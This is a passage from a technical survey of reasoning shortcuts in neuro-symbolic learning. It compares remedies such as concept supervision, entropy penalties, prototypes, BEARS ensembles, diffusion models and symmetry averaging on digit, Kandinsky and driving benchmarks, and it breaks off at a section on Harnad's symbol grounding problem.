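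Contrastive learning trains the network to give the same concepts to altered copies of one image, such as a digit shifted slightly to the left, and different concepts to different images. It discourages the same mergers as reconstruction, so at best it also leaves 36 assignments. Marconato and colleagues consider it easier to train, but it has no guarantee, and they list no trial of it on these tasks. The alterations must not change the concept, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. The usual version also treats all other images in a batch as different, even when some show the same digit.

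Entropy maximisation averages the network's predictions over a batch and rewards an average that is spread evenly over the possible values. With $k$ concepts, the penalty is

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H\big(p(c_i)\big),$$

where $p(c_i)$ is the average prediction for concept $i$ and $H$ is its entropy, scaled so that an even spread gives 1. Among definite readings of the toy digits, the penalty is lowest for the 36 that use four different symbols, provided the average covers both positions. It is cheap and easy to add, but nobody has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts.

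The penalty can also make predictions less accurate when a concept is rare. Annotators of BDD-OIA marked a person as an obstacle in 116 of about 16,000 training frames, or about 0.7%, but the penalty for that concept is lowest when the network's average prediction is 50%.

### Less confidence and better guesses

Smoothing limits how certain the network can be about any combination of concepts. If no combination can have a probability above 0.5, the network cannot settle on a single wrong reading. But it can still predict the right label every time by giving half its probability to "red light only" and half to "red light and pedestrian" for every scene with a reason to stop. The stricter limit from the finite-data proofs, which caps the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities, excludes this solution because "neither" has a probability of zero. It also excludes the correct reading,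 since being certain of the truth means giving every other combination a probability of zero. Smoothing therefore bounds the concept error but worsens the fit to the labels. The overview lists no trial of it on these tasks either.

Abductive Learning trains the extractor on pseudo-labels. Each pseudo-label is the combination of symbols that fits the label and is closest to the extractor's own guess. This needs no annotations, but it can repeat a wrong guess, as the exchange of pedestrians and red lights showed. The overview reports a proof by Yang and colleagues that the risk of a shortcut falls when the distance function is always zero. All combinations that fit the label then count as equally close, so the extractor's guess no longer affects which one is chosen. The pseudo-labels can still be wrong because nothing identifies the true combination.

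### Processing objects separately

In the earlier experiments, reading each digit separately removed every shortcut from ordinary MNIST addition. It removes none in the toy task, where the network has 60 possible readings whether it processes the digits of a pair separately or together. Separate processing helps when the same digit appears in several examples, because the network must then read it the same way each time, but no digit in the toy task appears in both examples.

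The remedy restricts the architecture and needs no annotations, but it does need the location of each object. For photographs, this usually means adding an object detector, whose errors cause errors in the concepts.

### Trials on even and odd digits

The most detailed comparison uses MNIST-EvenOdd, the task with only 16 of the 100 digit pairs. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested reconstruction, entropy maximisation, concept supervision and their combinations, using a network that processes each digit separately. The concept supervision covered every occurrence of the digits 4 and 9. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) repeated the trial with the same code in *Right for the Right Reasons*. The table gives the concept F1 from 2023, followed by that from the repetition.

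| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% / 4% | 0.2% / 4% | 0.3% / 5% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% / 7% | 0.1% / 1% | 0.0% / 5% |
| Entropy | 0.1% / 1% | 0.1% / 1% | 53.9% / 55% |
| Concepts | 0.1% / 1% | 21.5% / 22% | 0.2% / 12% |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.2% / 9% | 0.1% / 1% | 38.1% / 61% |
| Reconstruction and concepts | 1.9% / 1% | 61.5% / 46% | 0.2% / 10% |
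| Entropy and concepts | 88.0% / 96% | 41.5% / 31% | 98.6% / 98% |
| All three | 96.2% / 98% | 47.2% / 35% | 98.5% / 95% |

(The repetition took its scores for untreated systems from Bortolotti and colleagues.)

No single remedy worked for all three designs. In theory, reconstruction should have removed 34 of the 35 shortcuts, because only two of the 36 readings that fit the sums give each of the ten digits a different value: the correct one and one that swaps even and odd digits. A network could still learn the swapped reading, which satisfies the penalty completely but gets every digit wrong.

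In the repetition, reconstruction did not even prevent mergers. The collapse was 0.70 in all three designs, so the networks used three of the ten symbols. Three are enough to get every sum right. A network can read 0 and 6 as 3, 2 and 8 as 5, and 4 as 7, and it can read the odd digits with the same three symbols. Reconstruction may have failed because the style description carried the digit's identity or because the penalty was too weak.

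The result for concept supervision is more surprising, because annotating the 4s and 9s should leave only the correct reading. The even-digit sums determine every even digit once the 4 is known, and the odd-digit sums determine every odd digit once the 9 is known. (The constraint repair described earlier also needed two digits for this task.) Yet DeepProbLog scored 0.1%, so it must have misclassified even the annotated 4s and 9s. The Semantic Loss scored about 20%, as a network would if it learned just those two digits. Marconato and colleagues chose the training settings by label scores, which may have given the annotations too little weight.

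Adding the entropy penalty to these annotations raised DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks to between 88% and 99%. The annotations already excluded every shortcut, so the penalty must have helped training reach the correct reading, probably by steering it away from readings that use few symbols. The penalty helped the Semantic Loss less. Marconato and colleagues suggest this is because the Semantic Loss gets its labels from a separate neural layer, which can adapt to poor concepts.

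The two trials agree on which remedies work for which design, but their results differ by up to 23 points for some combinations of design and remedies. Most of the large differences are in combinations whose results also varied widely between runs. Andolfi and Giunchiglia write that DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks perform comparably to their own method only with all three remedies, but in their results both systems do as well with just entropy and concept supervision, without reconstruction.

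Some of these methods conflict when combined. Smoothing keeps the network uncertain, whereas concept supervision rewards certainty and reconstruction needs concepts that carry as much information as possible. A network therefore cannot fully satisfy smoothing and either of the other two. Each added penalty also needs a weight, and good weights become harder to find as penalties accumulate. In the 2023 trial, reconstruction lowered the label F1 of Logic Tensor Networks from 98% to 76%.

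### Anchoring each symbol to an example

Annotating every 4 and 9 in MNIST-EvenOdd takes about 3,400 annotations if the 16 pairs are equally common. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method uses ten annotated images, one of each digit. It changes how the network turns an image into a concept.

The network first converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position in space. For each digit $c$, the system averages the embeddings of the annotated examples to get a prototype $\mu_c$. It then classifies a new image by how close its embedding $z$ is to each prototype:

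$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - \mu_c\rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert z - \mu_{c'}\rVert^2)}$$

If there were only two prototypes, at squared distances of 1 and 3 from the image, the nearer one would get a probability of $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-3}) \approx 0.88$.

The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(x,c)\in Q}\log p(c\mid x) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NeSy}}(x,y;K)$$

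In each round, the system uses some of the annotated images to compute the prototypes and puts the others in $Q$. The first part of the loss rewards the network for classifying the images in $Q$ correctly, and is omitted if $Q$ is empty. The second part is the usual neuro-symbolic loss on the training set $\mathcal{D}$, which has only labels. The prototypes move as the network trains, but they are always the averages of the annotated examples. A task with several sets of mutually exclusive values, such as shapes and colours, has a separate embedding network for each set.

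Andolfi and Giunchiglia explain the method's success by how the second part of the loss moves an embedding:

$$\nabla_{z}\mathcal{L}_{\text{NeSy}} = 2\sum_{c}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{NeSy}}}{\partial p_c}\,p_c\Big(\mu_c - \sum_{c'}p_{c'}\mu_{c'}\Big)$$

The factor $p_c$ makes nearby prototypes influence the image more than distant ones, so the correction depends on both the rules and the image's similarity to the examples. The paper contrasts this with standard networks, but a standard network with a softmax last layer has a gradient of the same form, with freely learned weights in place of the prototypes. The difference is that the prototypes depend on annotated images, so the network cannot freely reassign a symbol to a different digit.

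Andolfi and Giunchiglia's guarantee depends on a clustering assumption: all images of a given digit must have the same nearest prototype, and different digits must have different ones. The nearest prototype may be the wrong one, so the network can still swap the names of 4s and 9s, but it can't split the images of one digit or merge those of two. One annotated image of a digit therefore fixes the name for all images of that digit. They proved that annotating one image of a digit leaves the same number of deterministic shortcuts as annotating all of them. With one annotated image of every digit, no shortcut remains.

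The assumption eliminates many wrong assignments before anyone annotates an image, including the 24 in the toy task that merge digits. A similar assumption appears in the work of He and Li. However, the loss does not guarantee that images will group this way, and in the work of Topan and colleagues the grouping sometimes failed even for digits.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, training produced the right groups. The next table gives the concept F1 over ten runs. The three comparison methods in the middle of the table used the same ten annotated images, plus shifted, rotated and distorted copies of them.

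| Use of the ten images | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Training on them first | 55% | 42% | 39% |
| Training on them first and throughout | 81% | 71% | 64% |
| Returning to them before every pass through the data | 81% | 94% | 19% |
| Prototypes | 96% | 98% | 95% |

A fourth design, which builds the constraints into the network's output, went from 1% to 95% with prototypes. The results are strong evidence that the method makes good use of few annotations on this task. However, the prototype systems used a different image network from the others, which may explain some of the gain.

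Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tested Abductive Learning on this task. Its concept F1 rose from 3% without annotations to 93% when it trained on the ten annotated images first and kept using them throughout training, but its label F1 fell from 31% to 17%.

With prototypes, the label F1 of the Semantic Loss fell from 99% to 74%, although the network still got 97% of the sums right. Most of the drop is probably due to how the F1 scores are averaged. The test data contain only three sums (6, 10 and 12). If the average also includes any other sum that the network predicts, even one stray prediction adds a class with an F1 of zero and lowers the score to about 75%.

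### Examples of shapes and colours

The Kandinsky task needed nine annotated figures, one for each combination of three shapes and three colours. An object detector cut out the figures, and separate networks processed shape and colour.

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only: concepts | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| Training on the examples first: concepts | 91% | 90% | 90% |
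| Prototypes: concepts | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| Training on the examples first: labels | 80% | 76% | 74% |
| Prototypes: labels | 99% | 88% | 78% |

All figures are F1 scores. Ordinary networks that first trained on the nine examples, with about 160 altered copies of each, did almost as well on the concepts, so the examples account for most of the improvement in the concepts here. The prototypes mainly improved the labels.

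The systems trained only on labels answered a yes-or-no question correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so their poor concepts are a failure of training and not shortcuts in the strict sense. In an earlier test by Bortolotti and colleagues on a Kandinsky task, DeepProbLog predicted labels much more accurately, but its concepts were equally poor. Bortolotti and colleagues used a different image network, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained for only ten passes through the data, which may explain why Andolfi and Giunchiglia's version of DeepProbLog failed to learn the labels.

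The method can also handle values without an example, as long as each set has at least two values that do have one. It places the missing prototype at a random point near the average of the known ones, scaling the random step so that the new prototype is very likely to be no farther from that average than the farthest known one. But DeepProbLog's concept F1 on the Kandinsky task fell from 94% to 65% when one value had no example, and to 42% when two had none.

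### Why driving images remain hard

Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 dashcam images from BDD-OIA with all 21 concepts, for a total of 2,646 values. They used DeepProbLog with a separate extractor for each concept.

| Training | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Concept accuracy | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61% | 8% | 62% | 0.82 |
| Training on the 126 images first | 52% | 5% | 82% | 0.85 |
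| Training on them throughout | 53% | 11% | 81% | 0.51 |
| Prototypes | 41% | 16% | 60% | 0.35 |

The paper's abstract lists BDD-OIA among the tasks with significant improvements. Concept F1 doubled, but only to 16%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the choice of driving actions got worse. Most concepts are absent from most scenes, so a network that reported no concepts would be correct about 88% of the time on the training frames. The prototype system reports more of the concepts, which lowers its collapse, but many of its reports are wrong.

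Marconato and colleagues had obtained much higher scores on the same data in 2023.

| Training | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Labels and entropy | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| Labels and concepts | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| Labels, concepts and entropy | 68.3% | 61.7% |

The difference between 39% and 8% for training on labels alone is too large to come from chance. Both groups started from features extracted by a pretrained object detector, but Andolfi and Giunchiglia used their own networks and training settings. The two studies may also have computed F1 differently. For a concept that occurs in 1% of scenes and that the network never reports, F1 is 0 if it is computed only for "present", and almost 50% if it is averaged over "present" and "absent". The two sets of scores are therefore not directly comparable. The studies also used different amounts of supervision,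 since 126 images are less than 1% of the training data.

Several of the remedies are hard to apply to such images. The system would need extra information, such as the outline of each pedestrian, to redraw a street scene from 21 concepts. The separate extractors in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiment each received a summary of the whole frame, so the one for "red light" could still respond to pedestrians.

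The annotations are also a problem. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames with pedestrians crossing the road. Annotators marked the pedestrians in the first frame, where they were the only reason to stop, but not in the second, where the light was also red. The label "person" in this data set therefore seems to mean "a person is why the car stopped", and a perfect detector of people would lose points on the second frame. Even a network that reproduced the annotations exactly could be dangerous under the emergency rule, because an ambulance that ignores red lights has to detect those pedestrians.

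In another pair of frames, annotators marked a rider in both, although the rider had moved away by the second. They could use the preceding video to work out why the car had stopped, but the network receives only one frame. Some scenes are labelled with both "move forward" and "stop" as correct actions. The rarest concept appears in just 100 training frames. With so few examples, a network may fail to learn a concept even without a shortcut.

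### Pretrained models as annotators

A vision-language model, which has learned from images and text, could annotate the concepts at much lower cost than people. Marconato and colleagues expect that pretraining already provides some of the benefit of concept supervision and of training on many tasks. For instance, a model probably has to distinguish basic colours and shapes to match millions of images with their captions.

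The overview nevertheless expresses caution about using vision-language models as annotators. It cites 2025 work by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues as evidence that these models can misidentify even basic visual concepts and so add considerable noise to training. Vision-language models have improved quickly since then, so these findings do not establish how well models released in 2026 would annotate these concepts, and the overview cites no newer trial that does.

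The effect of noise depends on what the annotations are for. If an annotator distinguishes pedestrians from red lights correctly 80% of the time, a correct extractor will agree with most of the annotations, while one that swaps the two will disagree with most of them. Even poor annotations can therefore rule out a swap. They are less useful for teaching the network to recognise a half-hidden pedestrian, and if the annotator always misses pedestrians at night, the extractor may learn to miss them too. The driving labels would not reveal this error when the light was also red.

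## Trials of models that signal which symbols are unreliable

The remedies so far all try to rule out every interpretation of the concepts except the correct one. When the annotations this requires are too expensive or too noisy, an engineer can instead aim for an extractor that is uncertain about the concepts the training signal doesn't determine and confident about the rest. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*. They call such a model shortcut-aware and require that it still predict labels accurately, without needing expensive annotations.

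Suppose a dashcam image shows a pedestrian and no red light. An extractor that swaps the two concepts assigns all its probability to "red light only", so an ambulance using the emergency rule, which lets it pass red lights, drives on. A shortcut-aware extractor might instead assign half its probability to "pedestrian only" and half to "red light only". Under the normal rule it still predicts "stop" with certainty, because both readings imply it. Under the emergency rule only the second reading implies "go", so "go" gets a probability of 0.5, and an engineer can program the ambulance to stop in such cases. The ambulance would then also stop at red lights with nobody in the road, because the extractor splits its probability the same way for those scenes.

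### Why ordinary predictors are confident and wrong

Ordinary training does not encourage this uncertainty, because an extractor that puts nearly all its probability on one wrong reading fits the labels just as well. Training also tends to reinforce whichever reading already has the highest probability, so most networks end up with nearly all of it on one reading.

Researchers measure the problem with expected calibration error. They group a network's predictions by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions, and average the differences. A network that is 98% confident in its digit predictions but right only half the time has an error of 0.48.

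Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on MNIST-Half. Its four training sums (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4) leave two shortcuts, both affecting only 2, 3 and 4. All three got 98% or 99% of the labels right but only about 43% of the digits. If both orders of each pair are equally common, 0s and 1s also make up about 43% of the digits (6 of every 14), so the networks seem to have read every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly.

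The results on new pairs of the same digits fit this explanation. In these pairs, 0s and 1s make up 39% of the digits, and the networks again read 39% correctly. DeepProbLog got 6% of the new sums right, or about 1 in 18, and 1 + 1 is the only one of the 18 new ordered pairs whose sum is still correct under either shortcut.

The calibration error was about 0.70 for the concepts but at most 0.02 for the labels, so a user who checked only the confidence in the labels would have had no warning. (The concept figure seems too high. A network that is certain of everything and right 43% of the time has an error of 0.57. The figures are safer for comparing methods than as absolute values.)

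### Why independent concepts rule out most doubt

Most neuro-symbolic predictors could not express the right kind of uncertainty even if training rewarded it, because they treat the concepts as independent given the image. This assumption saves a great deal of computation. For the 21 yes-or-no concepts of BDD-OIA, an extractor that assumes independence outputs 21 probabilities, while a full distribution over their combinations needs about 2.1 million.

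Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of this assumption in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*. Their example is XOR on two handwritten bits. If the images show 1 and 0, the label is 1, and the possible readings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A shortcut-aware model gives each of them a probability of 0.5. Each bit, taken alone, is then equally likely to be 0 or 1. An independent model with those probabilities has to multiply them:

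| Reading | XOR label | Shortcut-aware model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If an independent model splits its probability evenly between the two readings, the probability of the correct label falls from 1 to 0.5, so it can get the label right only by committing to one reading. In van Krieken and colleagues' experiment, all 20 runs of such a model learned the labels, but 11 of them confidently swapped 0 and 1.

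The same difficulty arises whenever two readings differ in two concepts. An independent extractor that gives some probability to both readings must also give some to the two combinations that take one concept from each. The label stays certain only if those combinations also imply it. In the earlier driving example, DeepProbLog could therefore mix "red light only" with "both" but not with "pedestrian only". Van Krieken and colleagues proved that independent models can be shortcut-aware only in extremely rare cases.

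In 2025, Faronius and Dos Martires questioned whether the independence assumption limits neuro-symbolic systems in typical settings. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the problem used in that argument has no reasoning shortcuts, so it cannot reveal this limitation. They concede that a language such as DeepProbLog can represent any distribution if the programmer adds random variables. For XOR, one extra coin toss that decides whether to swap both bits would be enough. But standard benchmarks fix the program in advance and leave out such variables.

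Removing the assumption makes doubt possible, but training may still favour a single reading. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore also changed the loss. Their network sees both images at once and gives a probability for each of the four combinations. If $\mathcal{C}_y$ is the set of combinations that imply the label $y$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_y|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_y} \log\big(|\mathcal{C}_y|\; p(c \mid x)\big)$$

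It reaches its minimum of zero when the network spreads its probability evenly over $\mathcal{C}_y$. The trained network predicted the labels correctly and gave each valid combination a probability of about 0.5.

An independent model trained with this loss can do no better than give every bit a probability of 0.5, so it predicts the label no better than chance. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) confirmed this with a model that got 50.1% of the labels right.

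The loss also has a drawback for models without the independence assumption, because it spreads probability over every combination that fits the current label, including those that other training examples rule out. In ordinary MNIST addition, ten pairs of digits sum to 9, and the loss would push the model to give each pair a probability of 0.1. But a shared extractor can learn all ten digits from the full set of sums, so the model doesn't need to remain uncertain about the pair.

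### An ensemble trained to disagree

BEARS, the method of Marconato and colleagues, gets around the independence assumption by training several extractors, each of which can treat the concepts as independent, and averaging their outputs. If one extractor assigns probability 1 to (1, 0) and another assigns probability 1 to (0, 1), their average assigns 0.5 to each and 0 to the other two combinations. Because every extractor predicts the right label, the average does too.

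This works only if the members learn different readings. BEARS trains them one after another, and for each training example the member numbered $t$ maximises

$$\log p_t(y \mid x; K) \;+\; \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(c \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(c \mid x)\Big) \;+\; \gamma_2\, H\big(p_t(c \mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct labels. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to reward a member whose concepts differ from the ensemble's average. If both members of a two-member ensemble assign probability 1 to (1, 0), this term is 0. If one assigns probability 1 to (1, 0) and the other to (0, 1), it is log 2, about 0.69, the largest possible value for two members. The third term rewards uncertainty within a single member. The weights are $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$.

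Under the idealised assumptions of the earlier proofs, a large enough ensemble of this kind can reach the greatest uncertainty about the symbols that is compatible with correct labels. This may require as many members as there are readings of the symbols that fit the labels, but Marconato and colleagues used 5 members for the digit and Kandinsky tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA.

BEARS was compared with four general methods for reducing overconfidence. Dropout switches off random parts of a trained network and averages the results. The Laplace approximation averages over small changes to a trained network's weights. Probabilistic concept bottlenecks output a range of values for each concept. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained with a diversity term that ignores the rules. The next table gives the concept calibration error on MNIST-Half, first for pairs like those in training and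 then for new pairs.

| Method | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.87 |
| Dropout | 0.69 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.87 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.59 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.73 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.86 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.64 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.87 |
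| BEARS | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.36 / 0.32 |

Dropout and the Laplace approximation start from one trained network and stay close to it, so they rarely produce a different reading of the digits. The deep ensemble barely helped Logic Tensor Networks, probably because all its members had learned the same shortcut.

BEARS did not improve the accuracy of the digit concepts, which stayed at 43% and 39%. The ensembles still got at most 8% of the new sums right, but they were less confident in their wrong answers. The calibration error of the labels on new pairs fell from 0.92 to 0.39 for DeepProbLog, but only from 0.95 to 0.75 for the Semantic Loss, perhaps because a separate neural layer produces the labels in that design.

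According to Marconato and colleagues, BEARS was rightly uncertain about every digit except 0, although their appendix lists both 0 and 1 as unaffected by shortcuts. Both statements can be true because the network classifies every image of a 1 correctly, but one of the two shortcuts also classifies 3s as 1. This makes an output of "1" unreliable, but not an output of "0", which only images of 0 produce.

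On MNIST-EvenOdd, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's concept calibration error from 0.81 to 0.25 on familiar pairs and from 0.85 to 0.25 on new ones. It also raised label accuracy from 71% to 93%, though the model identified only 5% of the digits correctly.

For the real driving images in BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog alone and grouped the concepts by the action they justify.

| Method | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Error, all concepts | Forward or stop | Right turn | Left turn |
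|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 34% | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Laplace approximation | 67% | 34% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Deep ensemble | 72% | 35% | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 68% | 42% | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| BEARS | 70% | 42% | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

BEARS was the best calibrated by every measure but lost two points of label F1. (In every row except the one for the Laplace approximation, the error for all concepts is higher than the error for any single group, so it cannot be an average of the group errors.) The probabilistic bottleneck achieved most of the improvement within the three groups, though it has no term that seeks out different shortcuts, so much of the gain may come from reducing overconfidence in general. This trial did not test the models on unfamiliar scenes.

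The ensemble makes training slower. On MNIST-Half, the fifth member of a DeepProbLog ensemble took 0.073 units of time per batch, compared with 0.011 for ordinary DeepProbLog, and all five members have to be trained. Marconato and colleagues call the training time comparable to that of a deep ensemble, but they report 0.017 for a deep ensemble member. The weights also need careful tuning. If they are too low, the members converge on the same shortcut, and if they are too high, the members disagree but fit the labels poorly.

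### Choosing what to annotate

An engineer with a limited budget can use the model's uncertainty to decide which concepts to annotate. Marconato and colleagues tried this on the Kandinsky task. They first annotated 10 red squares, because DeepProbLog could not learn the labels without some initial help. In each later round, they gave the model the shape and colour of the 10 figures it was most uncertain about, then continued training.

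With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 such annotations. Ordinary DeepProbLog levelled off at about 75%, no better than when the figures were chosen at random. When a network is confident about its mistakes, its confidence cannot be used to find them. Neither alternative reached 90%, so the experiment does not show how many annotations BEARS saved.

The saving in annotation also depends on what the engineer already knows. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes reached a similar concept score on a Kandinsky task with only nine annotated figures, although their networks and training differed. When the list of possible values is short, picking one example of each may therefore take less work than training an ensemble to find the doubtful ones.

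### Filling in the concepts step by step

A single network can also represent dependent concepts if it predicts them in stages. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*. Their model starts with every concept hidden. At each step, the network uses the image and the concepts already filled in to predict the rest, then keeps some of these predictions.

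In the XOR example, the network might first give each value of the left bit a probability of 0.5 and draw one. The next step takes the image and the drawn bit as input, so the network can set the right bit to the opposite value with certainty. Over many draws, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each come up half the time, and the label is always right. Within one step the model still treats the concepts as independent, so it can use the same efficient calculations as other predictors. The dependence comes from conditioning each step on the previous ones. If the model filled in both bits in a single step, the earlier problem would return.

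Diffusion models normally learn by restoring data that someone has partly hidden, but here nobody knows the true concepts. The training procedure therefore draws a guess from a distribution $q$ over combinations that imply the correct label, hides some of the guessed values, and trains the network to restore them. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\frac{v'_t}{1 - v_t}\sum_i \log p(c_i \mid c^t, x)}_{\text{concepts}} \;+\; \underbrace{v'_t \sum_j \log \sum_{\tilde{c}} p(\tilde{c} \mid c^t, x)\,\mathbb{1}\{\beta(\tilde{c})_j = y_j\}}_{\text{labels}}\Big] \;-\; \underbrace{H(q)}_{\text{spread}}$$

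Here $c$ is the guess, $c^t$ is that guess with some values hidden, and $v_t$ is the expected share of values still visible at time $t$. This share falls from 1 to 0, so its rate of change $v'_t$ is negative, which turns the logarithms into penalties. The first part penalises the network for failing to restore the guess. The second is the usual probabilistic loss, computed from the partly hidden concepts. The third rewards a wide spread of guesses, so that training covers many of the combinations that fit.

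Drawing a guess that satisfies the rules is NP-hard in general, so large tasks need approximations. One such task is path planning, in which the input is a picture of a map, the concepts are how difficult each cell is to cross, and a standard search algorithm finds the route with the lowest total difficulty. Many different sets of difficulty values lead to the same route. Van Krieken and colleagues report state-of-the-art accuracy among neuro-symbolic predictors on tasks that include path planning and rule-based driving, together with strong calibration.

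### Averaging over the symmetries of the rules

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf propose a method for rules with known symmetries that needs less computation. A symmetry is a reversible renaming of the concepts that never changes the label, such as flipping both bits in XOR. They argue that if labels are the only evidence, the probabilities the extractor assigns to concept values should not change under such a renaming. The only distribution with this property is uniform across concept values that the renamings can turn into one another.

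The method trains an ordinary network, applies every renaming $g$ in the set of symmetries $G$ to its output, and averages the results:

$$\bar{p}(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} p(g^{-1} \cdot c \mid x)$$

For XOR, a network that was certain of (1, 0) now assigns a probability of 0.5 each to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The label probabilities stay the same, and the network needs no retraining.

Their main test uses single digits from 0 to 5. The label identifies 0 but does not distinguish 1 from 2, or 3, 4 and 5 from one another. They compared their method with their own implementations of the other methods.

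| Method | Networks | Passes through the data | Label accuracy | Calibration error on 0 | Calibration error on 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.002 | 0.588 |
| Symmetry averaging | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Uniform-target loss | 1 | 4 | 99.5% | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| Diffusion model | 1 | 4 | 99.3% | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| Diffusion model | 1 | 40 | 99.7% | 0.002 | 0.021 |
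| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 99.7% | 0.007 | 0.102 |
| BEARS, stronger disagreement | 5 | 20 | 67.8% | 0.656 | 0.185 |

All the methods except the last version of BEARS removed most of the overconfidence while keeping the labels and the reading of 0 intact. The diffusion model needed ten times as many passes through the data to come close to symmetry averaging, and 1,000 random draws to estimate its probabilities for each image. In a second test, on XOR, it failed to learn the labels at all in 2 of 20 runs.

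The comparison favours symmetry averaging because that method received the correct symmetries in advance, whereas BEARS and the diffusion model had to learn the same uncertainty through training. Calibration error also favours methods that give the possible readings exactly equal probabilities. In the XOR test, 11 of 20 ordinary networks learned the swapped reading, so an ensemble of all 20 gave the wrong reading a probability of about 0.55. Because it favoured the wrong answer nearly every time, its calibration error was 0.53. Yet the ensemble was almost as uncertain as possible, which is what shortcut-awareness requires.

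An engineer who supplies a false symmetry can often detect the mistake from a drop in label accuracy. When Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf wrongly treated 0, 1 and 2 as interchangeable, label accuracy fell to 83.5%, although the calibration error on the other digits stayed low. Leaving out a real symmetry is harder to notice, because the labels stay correct while the model remains overconfident about the affected digits.

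The more serious limitation is that many shortcuts are not reversible. Both shortcuts on MNIST-Half give two different digits the same name, so no renaming can undo them. The only reversible renaming that fits the sums keeps every digit the same. Symmetry averaging would therefore change neither the network's errors nor its confidence on this task, where BEARS helped.

### Doubt without an answer

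A shortcut-aware model can warn a user not to rely on the symbol "pedestrian", but determining whether there is a pedestrian in the road requires annotations, another task or some other source of evidence. For a small task with known rules and data, counting the shortcuts before training identifies the ambiguous concepts. The shortcut-aware model is more useful when nobody knows which combinations of concepts the training data contain, or when there are too many concepts for such a count.

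A model can also be uncertain about a symbol because the image is unclear, as when a pedestrian is half hidden behind a van. Annotating more clear images would resolve uncertainty caused by a shortcut, but not this kind. An ensemble offers a way to separate the two, because its total uncertainty is the disagreement between its members plus their average individual uncertainty. Marconato and colleagues use this decomposition to derive their training objective, but they do not report the two parts separately.

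Disagreement within an ensemble is stronger evidence that a symbol is unreliable than agreement is that it is reliable. If training picks either reading of XOR with equal probability, five independently trained networks will all pick the same one in about 6% of cases, and the ensemble will appear certain. BEARS trains its members to differ to prevent this, but five members cannot represent all six readings of the even digits in MNIST-EvenOdd. Even twenty members can cover only a tiny part of the readings that the driving rules allow.

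The rules may also omit a concept, as they omit stop signs in the earlier driving example. To get the label right at a stop sign, every member has to report a red light or a pedestrian. The members may disagree about which one, and the user would then see that the models are uncertain. But neither is in the scene, so none of the alternatives is correct.

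## Whether correct concept prediction answers Harnad's question

Suppose a remedy works perfectly, and the dashcam network labels red lights and pedestrians exactly as careful annotators would. By the standard of research on shortcuts, its symbols are now correctly grounded. Marconato and colleagues cite Harnad for the symbol grounding problem, which they describe as connecting perceptual data with abstract concepts. They judge a symbol by whether it matches what it is "meant to represent". Harnad, however, asked how a symbol's meaning could belong to the system itself and not depend on the people who interpret it.

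### Ability and borrowed meaning

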